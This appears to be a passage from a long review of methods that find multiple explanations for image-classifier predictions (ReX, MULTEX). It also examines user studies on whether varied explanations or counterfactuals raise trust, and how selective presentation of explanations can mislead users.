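This definition doesn't depend on confidence. An ImageNet network divides a total score of 1 among 1,000 classes, so a class can in principle rank first with a score barely above 0.001. Shitole and colleagues instead required 90% of the original confidence, whether or not the class ranked first.

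Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.40 for "boat" and 0.30 for "bridge". A region that scores 0.37 for "boat" and 0.45 for "bridge" passes the 90% test, because it keeps more than 90% of the original "boat" score, but fails the test in MULTEX, because its top class is "bridge". A region that scores 0.10 for "boat" and less for everything else fails the 90% test and passes the one in MULTEX. If the original confidence is above 0.56, a region that passes the 90% test always has the right top class, because its score for that class is more than half of the total.

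### Ranking the pixels

MULTEX starts from a ranking of the pixels by ReX, an earlier tool described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). ReX ranks pixels by responsibility, a notion from the theory of actual causality, which defines formally when one event causes another. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. A pixel in a five-pixel explanation therefore has a responsibility of at least 0.2.

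Computing this exactly would take far too long, so ReX approximates it:

1. Split the photograph at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest masked.
2. Give a rectangle a responsibility of 1 if it is enough alone, or 0.5 if it needs one other rectangle.
3. Split the promising rectangles into four again and repeat. If a rectangle needs a partner, keep the partner visible meanwhile. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four are equally responsible.
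4. Start again from a new random split, 20 times by default, and average the results.

The averages form a landscape whose peaks suggest where explanations lie. For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of its middle, the landscape had a peak on each side of the person. After 100 rounds, the peak at the rear tyre dominated, but the other remained. The rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label "bus", whereas an explanation built around the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one.

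To save time, ReX by default refines only the smallest combination that passes at each stage. If one rectangle contains a boat's hull and another its sail, a single split may give a detailed ranking for only one of them. The random restarts reduce this problem, but a second explanation can still have a poor ranking.

### Moving the searchlight

MULTEX then searches the landscape with several circular searchlights:

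1. Place a circle at random and show the classifier only the pixels inside it.
2. If the top class is wrong, enlarge the circle a few times. If that fails, restore its size and move it towards pixels with higher average responsibility.
3. When the class is right, shrink the result. Mask everything, then add back the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until the class returns.
4. Once all the searchlights have finished, compute the Dice coefficient for every pair of explanations and keep the largest group in which no pair exceeds the limit. If two groups are equally large, keep the one that covers less of the photograph.

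The *Multiple Explanations* page of ReX's documentation describes a slightly different default for the second step, in which a searchlight that fails jumps to a random place. In the page's example, an image of a peacock, ReX finds four explanations that share no pixels. By default, ReX uses ten searchlights and allows no overlap.

Each explanation's pixels come from a single circle because two explanations can have no overlap and still look the same. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a dog cut into thin horizontal strips, with the odd strips in one explanation and the even strips in the other. The Dice coefficient of the two explanations is 0, but a person sees the same dog in both. Pixels from a single circle are less likely to interleave. But the circle makes it harder to find an explanation made of separate pieces, such as the two ends of a bus behind a person. MULTEX did find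 one in a preliminary test, but Chockler and colleagues have not studied such explanations systematically.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Byra and Skibbe's search trades off the class score against an overlap penalty, so it can accept a useless patch because it is new, or a repeated mask because its score is high. MULTEX rejects a repeated explanation whatever its score, and it only considers explanations that have already passed the class test. Its overlap limit is also easier to interpret than a penalty weight, because a Dice coefficient of 0.5 means the same degree of overlap for every photograph and network.

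But a small change in the limit can change the list abruptly. If a network needs any two of three equally large features, each pair of explanations has a Dice coefficient of 0.5. A user can see all three explanations with the limit at 0.5, but only one with it at 0.49.

The overlap limit also can't direct the search to other parts of the image, because it applies only after the search. If all ten searches end on the hull of a boat, the user gets one explanation, even if the sail would have been enough to support the prediction. A penalty on overlap at least pushes the next search away from the hull.

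### Why the search has to be approximate

One run of the classifier is enough to check whether a set of pixels is sufficient, but checking that the set is minimal may mean ruling out every smaller set inside it, and 50 pixels have about a quadrillion subsets. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* includes a proof that deciding whether a set is minimal is co-NP-complete. Roughly, anyone can refute a false claim of minimality by producing a smaller sufficient set, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm a true one.

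Finding a second explanation is no easier than finding the first. The MULTEX paper argues this by taking a photograph of, say, a peacock and attaching a patch, taken from another photograph, that is already known to be an explanation of "peacock". The patch is then one explanation of the combined image, so a second has to come from the original photograph. A fast method for finding second explanations would therefore also find first ones quickly.

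This proof is only a sketch, and it seems to assume that no explanation mixes pixels from the patch and the photograph. Chockler and colleagues also place the problem in a somewhat harder class, DP, using an older result about causal models. The comparison between first and second explanations doesn't depend on which class is right.

The number of explanations can also be enormous. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if at least half of an image's pixels are green, and the image is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal explanation. There are 6 such explanations with four pixels, 252 with ten, and about 10²⁹ with 100. No image with the same number of pixels can have more, because minimal explanations never contain one another and Sperner's theorem limits how many such sets can exist. If the explanations may not overlap, however, at most two can be chosen for the green image.

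Choosing the largest group of explanations within an overlap limit is NP-hard, even when all the explanations are already known. Chockler and colleagues show this using independent set, a known hard problem where the goal is to pick as many nodes of a graph as possible with no edge between any two. They treat each node, together with its edges, as an explanation. Two of these explanations overlap exactly when an edge joins their nodes, so a fast way to choose explanations would also solve independent set quickly. MULTEX avoids the difficulty by keeping its list short, since ten candidates can form only 1,024 groups.

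### How the threshold changes the count

In the 2025 comparison, Chockler and colleagues ran both tools on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and allowed no overlap between explanations. They tested MULTEX once with its own rule and once with the added requirement that an explanation keep 90% of the original confidence. The table shows the share of photographs with more than one explanation.

| Network | MULTEX, 90% floor | Structured attention graphs, 90% floor | MULTEX, no floor |
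|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48% | 30% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt | 13% | 28% | 98% |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 10% | 31% |

For ResNet50, removing the floor raises the average number of explanations per photograph from about 1.7 to 3.4. The effect on ConvNeXt is much larger, and Chockler and colleagues conclude that this network needs few pixels to rank a class first but many to give it a high score. Suppose four parts of a photograph each make "boat" the top class with a score of 0.30, and only all four together reach 0.90. Without a floor there are four explanations, and with a 90% floor there is one. The network behaves the same way in both cases, so the number of explanations means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

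The ranking of the two tools also depends on the network. MULTEX finds a second explanation more often on ResNet50, but the search over patches does so on the other two networks. Part of the patch search's lead could come from regions whose top class is wrong, but on ConvNeXt it returned results for a lower-ranked class on only 32 photographs, compared with a lead of almost 600. According to the paper's main text, the other networks follow the same pattern as ResNet50. This is true of the effect of the floor but not of this comparison.

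Structured attention graphs can explain the wrong class, as Chockler and colleagues complain, but mainly at low thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, 94% of the ResNet50 results were for the top class. At 1%, only 2% were, and one result was for a class in position 831. Shitole and colleagues used 90%, so the problem matters more for people who lower the threshold than for the original results.

The 2024 version of the paper reports a much more striking difference, with MULTEX finding multiple explanations for 96% of photographs and the older method for 11%. For this comparison, Chockler and colleagues required the patch search to meet their own definition and set no minimum confidence. The 96% matches the later figures for VGG19, a network of the type Shitole and colleagues studied.

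The patch search, run on VGG19 at its usual 90% setting, found more than one explanation for 17% of photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* gives two contradictory figures for this share, and the result supports the lower one, about 20%.

The number of explanations also depends on their size. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to find the highest-ranked explanation for 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, this explanation covered about 5% of the photograph for some large recent networks and about 25% for an older one. If every explanation covered 25% of a photograph, the older network could have at most four without overlap.

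The number of explanations also depends on what the images show. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied ReX to brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, and reported that no image in either collection had multiple explanations.

### The tennis racket

A photograph of a tennis player shows why a developer might want the extra explanations. VGG19 classifies it as "tennis racket", and the first explanation MULTEX finds is part of the racket, but the second is the player's shorts. In the paper's later version, the shorts alone get a confidence of 0.25, slightly more than the roughly 0.23 for regions that contain part of the racket.

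The first mask alone would not show that the network also predicts "tennis racket" when no racket is visible. The network probably does this because many training photographs of rackets include a player. A developer who knows this can test the network on photographs of players without rackets, or add such photographs to the training data.

Chockler and colleagues say the second explanation uncovers a misclassification. More precisely, the network labels the whole photograph correctly but would be wrong about the shorts. The small difference in confidence isn't good evidence that the network relies more on the shorts than on the racket.

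A confidence floor could have hidden the problem. A 90% floor would reject the shorts, at 0.25, if the network's confidence in the whole photograph was above about 0.28. A strict floor therefore removes weak explanations, but it may also remove the bad reason a developer is looking for. Without a floor, the developer has to check more explanations that may have little influence on the prediction for the full photograph.

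### Sufficient, necessary and complete

Whether a region is enough is only one of the things a user may want to know. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*, distinguish three kinds of pixel set:

- A sufficient set keeps the top class when everything else is masked.
- A necessary set changes the top class when it alone is masked.
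- A complete set does both.

Each set must be minimal. In the boat example, the hull and the sail are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, and the only complete set contains both. A user would therefore get two explanations by asking for sufficient sets but only one by asking for complete sets.

Kelly and Chockler prove that two complete sets must overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the photograph never makes a correct classification wrong. If the two sets shared no pixels, masking the second would leave the first fully visible. The first is sufficient, so the class would stay the same, and the second would therefore not be necessary. A tool that allowed no overlap could never return two complete explanations for such a classifier.

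Real networks are not monotonic. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, adding a few pixels to a set that was sufficient for "ladybug" changed the classification to "newt". A sufficient set therefore doesn't guarantee the same classification when slightly more of the image is visible.

Kelly and Chockler also add a confidence requirement to the definitions. The user chooses a fraction δ, and the set must reach at least δ times the original confidence. They separately look for sets that reproduce the original confidence exactly, and call the extra pixels this requires "adjustment pixels".

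These requirements produced very different sets of pixels for a photograph of a washbasin. ResNet50 classified the whole photograph as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set was sufficient for the same class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A set that was both sufficient and necessary scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph, and masking it changed the class to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.60 exactly required 82% of the photograph, because the adjustment pixels had to lower the network's confidence. Across the datasets and three networks tested, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, while complete sets with the original confidence covered about 53%.

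ReX's documentation warns that explanations can be very small and often have very low confidence, yet ReX's default minimum confidence is 0. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake leave open whether an explanation stops being credible below some level of confidence.

All of these results also depend on the fill value. ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after preprocessing, which isn't necessarily black. Nearly every masked image is then unlike anything in the training data. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake therefore treat the size of an explanation partly as a measure of how well a network handles such images. A network with small explanations may need little evidence, or it may be less affected by large blank areas.

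The group's papers differ on how much the choice of fill matters. The 2024 version of the MULTEX paper cites earlier work by the group as showing that the masking colour has almost no effect. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to brain scans, treats the right choice as an open question and says it often depends on the data, task and network. Jiang and colleagues' counts changed with the fill, which supports the view in *3D ReX*.

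Kelly and Chockler give a stricter definition, in which a set of pixels must be sufficient under a whole collection of replacements. If the collection includes every possible value for the other pixels, the set guarantees the classification. Such a set always contains an explanation for each single fill in the collection, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of those. One lemma in the paper reverses this inclusion, apparently by mistake. Larger explanations leave less room for a second one that doesn't overlap, so requiring several fills should lower the counts. Their experiments use only a fill of 0, so they don't show by how much.

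## Does a more varied set raise trust? The credit-scoring experiment of Tompkins, Singh and Miller

A developer can learn from a second explanation even if users never see it, as in the example of the tennis player's shorts. Some papers on these methods, including those on RelEx and MULTEX, claim that variety also benefits users, because people who see several explanations trust the model more. The works that these two cite give the claim little support, and an experiment that tested it directly found no effect on trust.

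### The citation trail

Zhang and colleagues write that learning diverse explanations can increase users' trust in black-box models, citing only the paper on DiCE, a method for producing varied counterfactual explanations. Chockler and colleagues write that people value having several explanations because this increases their confidence in the classification, and they cite the user study of structured attention graphs. They also cite a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller and *Patterns of Discovery*, a book by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, as reaffirming the increase in confidence and trust.

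But the confidence that Shitole and colleagues measured in the user study was the students' confidence in their own answers, not in the network.

Hanson's book, first published in 1958, is about how scientists observe and explain. Some of its arguments may apply to explanations in general, but it can't contain a measurement of how much users trust an image classifier.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He calls it a "running hypothesis" that people will understand transparent systems better and therefore trust them. One of his main findings is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes out of many.

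That finding could be an argument for showing only one or two explanations, or for showing several and letting users pick, but neither argument is about trust. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) use Miller's work to make the second argument in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*.

### DiCE and its simulated user

In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) designed DiCE for people who have received an unwelcome decision, such as a rejected loan application. A single counterfactual might be that a higher degree would have changed the decision, which doesn't help an applicant who can't go back to university. Offering several different suggestions makes it more likely that at least one is feasible. This is a good reason for variety, but it concerns what people can do about a decision, not whether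 they trust the model.

The method searches for the whole set of counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being far apart. For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, the diversity term is

diversity = 1 − 1 / (1 + d)²

This is 0 if the two are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and 0.89 at a distance of 2. Suppose one counterfactual raises the applicant's income by $10,000. A second that raises it by $10,500 would bring almost no reward, while one that leaves the income alone and closes several credit accounts would bring much more. (For longer lists, the term is the determinant of a matrix with the entry 1 / (1 + distance) for every pair, and one exact duplicate is enough to reduce it to 0.)

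The objective also penalises distance from the applicant's real data. With two counterfactuals and the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, moving one counterfactual a unit further from the applicant adds 0.25 to the penalty. If the move also takes it a unit further from the other counterfactual, the diversity term rises by 0.75 if the two were identical, but by only 0.14 if they were already one unit apart. The diversity term is therefore strong enough to separate duplicates, but it does little to spread the counterfactuals further.

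Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, covering bail, income and two kinds of credit decision, but not on people. They hypothesize that varied counterfactuals help people, because varied results helped users in studies of search engines and recommendation systems. In place of users, they used a simple program that received the applicant's data and the counterfactuals and guessed the model's decision on similar cases. For each new case, the program copied the decision of the most similar example.

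Even this simulated user gained little from variety. Its guesses were mostly about as good with sets from DiCE as with sets produced without the diversity term, except on one loan dataset. The guesses improved quickly as the number of counterfactuals rose, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for the program to approximate the model's behaviour reasonably well. They call an experiment with people the "gold-standard test" and leave it to future work. They also suggest studying whether longer lists make it harder for people to choose.

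Such tests are rare. Laugel and colleagues list 33 methods for generating diverse counterfactuals, and Röber and colleagues cite an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods evaluate them with users.

### Judging loan applications with zero to eight counterfactuals

In *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, Tompkins, Singh and Miller tested whether a more varied set of counterfactuals raises trust. Their model was a logistic regression that predicted credit risk from 23 applicant features and was right 73% of the time. They generated the counterfactuals with an older method for linear models rather than DiCE.

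Tompkins, Singh and Miller recruited 251 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 208 after removing those who gave nonsensical written answers. The participants played an intermediary, such as a loan officer, who must explain the model's decisions to applicants. They received $8.50 an hour plus 20 cents for each correct answer.

In the training phase, all participants saw the same eight applicants, four approved and four rejected. Depending on their group, they saw 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 counterfactuals beside each applicant's data. For one approved applicant, the first counterfactual lowered an external risk score from 78 to 68. The second raised the number of credit lines opened in the past year from 3 to 5 and the share of instalment loans from 29% to 37%. With either counterfactual, the applicant would have been rejected. Participants then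 explained the decision in their own words.

The groups with two or more counterfactuals were split again into high and low variety. Tompkins and colleagues measured variety as

variety = features changed by exactly one counterfactual / all features changed by any

In the example, the two counterfactuals change three features and share none, so the variety is 1. If one changed features A and B and the other changed B and C, the variety would be 2/3, because only two of the three features, A and C, appear once. Sets above 0.8 counted as high and sets at 0.67 or below as low, so a set could count as low even if two thirds of its features appeared only once. This may have made the contrast between the groups rather weak.

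The measure also covers only one meaning of variety. Laugel and colleagues distinguish variety in feature values, in recommended actions, and in trade-offs between qualities such as closeness and realism. Two counterfactuals that change the same feature in opposite directions recommend very different actions but would score 0 on this measure.

In the test phase, participants saw eight new applicants without decisions or counterfactuals. For each one, they predicted the model's decision and selected the features they thought mattered most for changing it. Afterwards they said whether they would have preferred more or fewer counterfactuals. They also used a five-point scale to answer four questions about their confidence in the model and whether it was predictable, reliable and efficient.

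### Trust stayed the same

Tompkins and colleagues found that neither the number of counterfactuals nor their variety had a significant effect on answers to any of the four trust questions. They give no p-values for these tests, but they do report the distribution of answers. Between 64% and 76% of people in the high-variety groups answered each question favourably, compared with 61% to 77% in the low-variety groups. The difference between the high- and low-variety groups was at most three percentage points on any question.

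With 75 people in the high-variety groups and 69 in the low-variety groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 15 points either way. The results therefore count against a large effect of variety on reported trust, but a real rise or fall of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The comparison with people who saw no counterfactuals is weaker. That group had 39 members, but its published percentages can't come from 39 people. For example, one of them is 17%, but six people out of 39 would be 15% and seven would be 18%. All the percentages fit a group of 12, or a multiple of 12, so the chart apparently leaves out some answers.

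The participants also had no direct evidence of the model's accuracy, because they saw its decisions but not whether the applicants later repaid their loans. It is therefore unclear what their trust could have been based on. If varied counterfactuals had raised that trust, the rise might not have been justified, since the model was wrong about a quarter of the time and a counterfactual doesn't show which decisions are wrong.

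Tompkins and colleagues note that they measured only perceived trust after brief exposure, and that reliance might show a different pattern. A real loan officer's trust could change over hundreds of applications as borrowers repaid or defaulted.

### Two counterfactuals or fewer

The number of counterfactuals did affect one measure of understanding. The feature score in the table is the sum of eight averages, one for each applicant. Each is the average weight the model gives to the features a person selected for that applicant.

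| Counterfactuals per applicant | People | Correct predictions out of 8 | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 5.64 | 2.39 |
| One | 25 | 5.60 | 3.74 |
| Two, low variety | 27 | 6.30 | 4.21 |
| Two, high variety | 30 | 6.00 | 3.61 |
| Four, low variety | 22 | 5.64 | 2.81 |
| Four, high variety | 21 | 5.62 | 3.36 |
| Eight, low variety | 20 | 5.55 | 2.34 |
| Eight, high variety | 24 | 5.46 | 2.37 |

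With the high-variety and low-variety groups combined, the feature scores for 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 counterfactuals were 2.39, 3.74, 3.89, 3.08 and 2.35. The number of counterfactuals had a significant effect (p < 0.001). People who saw eight chose features no better than people who saw none. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that eight counterfactuals may have overloaded participants with information.

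The pairwise tests support the claim that two counterfactuals were better than four or eight, but there was no significant difference between one and two. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that a second counterfactual helped, although the abstract can be read to mean that it did.

Variety had no overall effect on the feature score (p = 0.90), but this may be because opposite effects largely cancelled out. The low-variety group scored 0.60 higher when users saw two counterfactuals, while the high-variety group scored 0.55 higher when they saw four. Each difference is less than two standard errors, so both could be chance, but a larger study should check whether the effect of variety depends on the number of counterfactuals.

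The feature score may also exaggerate the harm done by long lists, because it averages the weights of the selected features, so people can score higher by selecting fewer. Suppose three features have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Someone who selects only the first gets 0.8, while someone who correctly selects all three gets 0.5. People who saw eight counterfactuals per applicant probably saw many more features change, and may have selected more of them for that reason.

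Predicting the model's decisions is a more direct test of understanding, and the groups differed little on it. Their averages ranged from 5.46 to 6.30 out of 8, and neither the number of counterfactuals (p = 0.09) nor their variety (p = 0.43) had a significant effect. The benefit of counterfactuals over no explanation, one of the main findings Tompkins and colleagues report, therefore appeared only in the choice of features.

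The participants' preferences were consistent with the feature scores. Of those who saw eight counterfactuals, 61% wanted fewer and 11% wanted more. Of those who saw one, two or four, about half were content with the number they saw.

### How far the result carries over to masks

Some weaknesses of the experiment would matter for any type of explanation. The eight groups were small, with 20 to 39 members each. Participants judged only credit applications, and none were recruited as experts. Tompkins and colleagues note that lay people are a reasonable stand-in for loan applicants, but a loan officer might make better use of a long list.

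The 43 exclusions could also have made the comparison unfair, because they apparently depended on answers that people wrote after being assigned to a group. If long lists of counterfactuals led more people to give up and write nonsense, the people remaining in those groups would be unusually patient or able.

For masks, the choice of model matters more than any of this, because the experiment used a logistic regression, where variety has comparatively little to reveal. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so all its counterfactuals cross the same straight boundary. Another counterfactual can show a user something about the weights of more features, but not a separate route to the decision. In the boat example, by contrast, a second mask shows that the sail is enough without the hull.

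Each participant also saw eight applicants, so even those given one counterfactual per applicant saw eight in total, and those given eight per applicant saw 64. If the single counterfactuals changed different features for different applicants, the first group also saw a varied set. Users of an image classifier could learn in the same way from single masks on several photographs of boats, some marking a hull and others a sail. Varied explanations of one prediction should therefore matter most to people who see only a few predictions, or who need to understand a particular one.

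Some evidence also favours giving people several explanations. Laugel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who received multiple explanations in a classification task understood more, by an objective measure, and were more satisfied. They also cite research on teaching medical students with analogies, where using a single analogy carried a high risk of misconceptions. These results concern understanding and satisfaction, so they partly conflict with the poor feature scores for long lists in the credit experiment, but not with its result on trust.

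### More explanation and confidence in wrong outputs

A rise in trust is useful only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) looked at both cases. Six radiologists used a model to help them judge from CT images whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. The model's normal accuracy was 93%, but the researchers selected the nodules so that it was wrong about half of them.

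For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy score. For another 12, they also saw its scores for visible attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness. For the last 12, they saw these scores and example images illustrating each attribute.

When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in its output regardless of how much explanation they got, and their diagnoses were best with the full explanation. When the model was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation. They diagnosed these nodules less accurately with the full explanation than with the malignancy score alone. Adding the attribute scores without the images made little difference.

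So the extra material seems to have made the model more persuasive without helping the radiologists spot its errors. Even so, five of the six said the attribute scores had helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the example images.

The study is small, and each version of the display used a different set of 12 nodules, so some of the differences may come from the nodules themselves. Gallée and colleagues also note that the radiologists worked from single two-dimensional images, without the three-dimensional view and patient history they normally have. This may have made them less sure of their own judgement and easier to influence.

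The study also varied the amount and form of explanation, not the number of reasons. The example images illustrated the same attributes as the scores, so they didn't offer an alternative explanation of the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses "varied" similarly, to cover highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Two masks with different content might affect people differently from one explanation in two forms. For instance, if the second mask for a "boat" prediction showed only water, it could give users a reason to doubt the model.

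### Ranges in place of a longer list

Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment measured reliance, which the credit study did not. Only counterfactuals given as ranges raised reliance significantly above its level when users got no explanation.

The abstract calls ranges superior to the other types of explanation, but the differences between the types were not statistically significant. One type can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly fails to, even if the two are almost equally effective.

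Greater reliance probably helped the participants in this experiment, because they tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they followed the AI. The same increase would have harmed the radiologists on the half of their cases where the model was wrong. Readers can't tell these situations apart if a study reports only how often people follow a model.

Ranges are also a compact way to present many counterfactuals. One sentence can say that the price would have been higher for any floor area between 120 and 150 square metres, whereas people in the credit study had to compare up to eight columns of numbers. This may be why ranges had an effect and long lists did not, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. But all the houses in such a range change the same feature, floor area. The result suggests a better format for similar explanations,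 but it doesn't show whether people would rely more on a model after seeing a second, different reason for its prediction.

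## What happens when someone chooses which explanation users see

Even if a longer list of explanations doesn't raise trust, someone could pick a good one from it. Zhang and colleagues make this case for RelEx, writing that end users can choose the mask that is "more appealing from a domain perspective" and still faithful to the black box. For example, a chemist could keep the mask that shows a clean ring and discard the one with stray bonds.

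The argument for choosing is that if every mask on the list is sufficient for the prediction, each one is a true statement about the model, so users aren't told anything false whichever one they see. People also find an explanation easier to follow when it uses evidence they know. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how to evaluate explanations, reports that most authors include plausibility, or fit with what people expect, among the properties they look for.

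But a true explanation can still leave someone with a false picture of the model.

### The hull and the empty lake

The classifier described earlier answers "boat" for either a hull or open water. For a photograph of a boat on a lake, an expert who selects masks that show the right reasons would keep the hull mask and discard the water mask, though both are faithful. The table compares the model's answers for four other photographs with what a user might expect.

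| Photograph | Model's answer | Expected after the hull mask alone | Expected after both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another boat on water | Boat | Boat | Boat |
| A boat on a trailer | Boat | Boat | Boat |
| An empty lake | Boat | Not a boat | Boat |
| An empty field | Not a boat | Not a boat | Not a boat |

The user who saw only the hull mask is wrong about one photograph, the one the model gets wrong. The mask showed that a hull is enough, but the user took it to mean that a hull is necessary. Choosing the mask did not change the model, whereas choosing among trained models changes the predictions people receive.

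Suppose the model accepts either a hull or a sail as evidence. A user who sees only the hull mask may underrate the model, which could waste some time but won't lead them to rely on it where it fails. Showing only one mask is therefore harmless if all the candidates are proper evidence, but it misleads users if it hides one that isn't. RelEx's molecules seem to be the harmless case, since Zhang and colleagues consider both masks correct for each molecule.

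Nobody knows which case applies until someone has inspected all the masks, and the search may have missed some. It also matters who chooses, because a user who picks from the full list has at least seen the water mask before setting it aside. Managers or patients who later receive only the chosen mask haven't seen the water mask, nor have users whose software made the choice.

Automatic selection becomes more misleading as the number of masks to choose from grows. Suppose each of a bad model's masks independently has a 30% chance of looking sensible to an expert. With one mask per prediction, 30% of the predictions appear well founded. If the software shows the most sensible of three masks, the figure rises to 66%, and with five it is 83%. Anyone who selects explanations this way should at least report how many they selected from.

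*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states that people judge plausibility by prior knowledge, which is independent of the model. Someone who chooses the sensible explanation in advance decides for users whether the model's steps make sense. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue and argues that users should first understand the steps a model took and then make that decision themselves.

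A more tolerant definition of plausibility doesn't solve this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, recommends allowing for several valid explanations instead of comparing each one with a single human explanation. That would be fairer to a mask over the sail, but the water mask, which is the one that would warn a user, would still fail. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* points out that explanations can help people see when not to trust a prediction, and that researchers often neglect this use.

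### An experiment in which selection helped

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which selecting which parts of an explanation to emphasize improved people's decisions. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that highlighted words to explain its predictions. For some participants, the researchers greyed out highlighted words that a panel of similar people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

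About 80 people judged randomly drawn reviews, and the model was wrong on about half of them. With the selected explanations, their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. Over-reliance, or how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong, fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. These figures imply that agreement with correct predictions barely changed (94% and 95%), so people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

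The likely reason is that many of the greyed-out words had pointed to the wrong answer. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%.

The gain did not appear on a fixed set of 20 reviews, either in this experiment or in an earlier one with 118 people. Lai and colleagues suspect that the fixed set was unrepresentative, because mistakes were concentrated on two of its reviews. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the benefit still comes from a single comparison.

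The task also favoured selection because participants could read each review and judge it for themselves. Highlighting was useful if it drew their attention to good evidence, whether or not it described the model well. They did not have to predict what the model would do with another review. They reported understanding the model better, on both the random and the fixed reviews, although the display played down some of the words the model had used. A model that treats "this" as a sign of a negative review will make mistakes on other reviews, and greying the word out makes this fault harder to notice, even if it helps users judge the review in front of them.

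Besides relevance, Lai and colleagues suggest selecting for abnormality, because people tend to mention unusual causes when they explain something. Under that rule, someone checking the boat classifier would see the water first.

### A bail model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far the choice of explanation can change people's trust in a bad model. Their model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Before building it, the researchers asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. All of the students said it should not use race or gender. Their top choices for inclusion were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

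The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could also show people the model itself. They wrote three explanations of it, each a different set of rules that gave almost the same predictions as the model. Each set explained the whole model rather than a single prediction.

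In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Same prediction as the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
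| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups averaged only about ten people, but the effect of showing race and gender is too large to be plausibly due to chance. About one in ten of the students who saw those features trusted the model, compared with a large majority of those who didn't. The students' written reasons fit this pattern. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the features students wanted raised trust further.

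The second explanation is the most informative for choosing between masks. It contained both the evidence the students wanted and the evidence they rejected, and almost nobody trusted the model. A company that wants people to trust its boat classifier therefore has a reason to leave out the water mask, even if it would show the hull mask too.

The misleading explanations were worse than a selected mask in one respect, because they were not faithful to the model, whereas a hull mask that passes the sufficiency test is at least true of the photograph. They could match the model's predictions without mentioning race because other features, such as a zip code, can reveal it. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme example in which two features always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation cites the other, yet the explanation matches the model's prediction in every case. The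 experiment shows that people's trust depends heavily on whether they see unacceptable evidence. It did not test whether they draw the same conclusions about a whole model from one explained prediction.

The six students who had not taken part in the main experiment could explore several explanations of the same model. They could ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but seeing several explanations seems to have lowered their trust by exposing a fault in the model. The credit experiment, which found no effect of variety on reported trust, used a model with no comparable fault to reveal.

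Lakkaraju and Bastani measured only what students said, and some of them might have behaved differently with real defendants.

### Noticing bad evidence and acting on it

Showing the bad evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge loan applicants with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges.

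Explanations helped people recognise that the model was unfair when gender was visible, but not when the university stood in for gender. An expert who screens explanations for right reasons could similarly approve a feature without realising what it stands in for.

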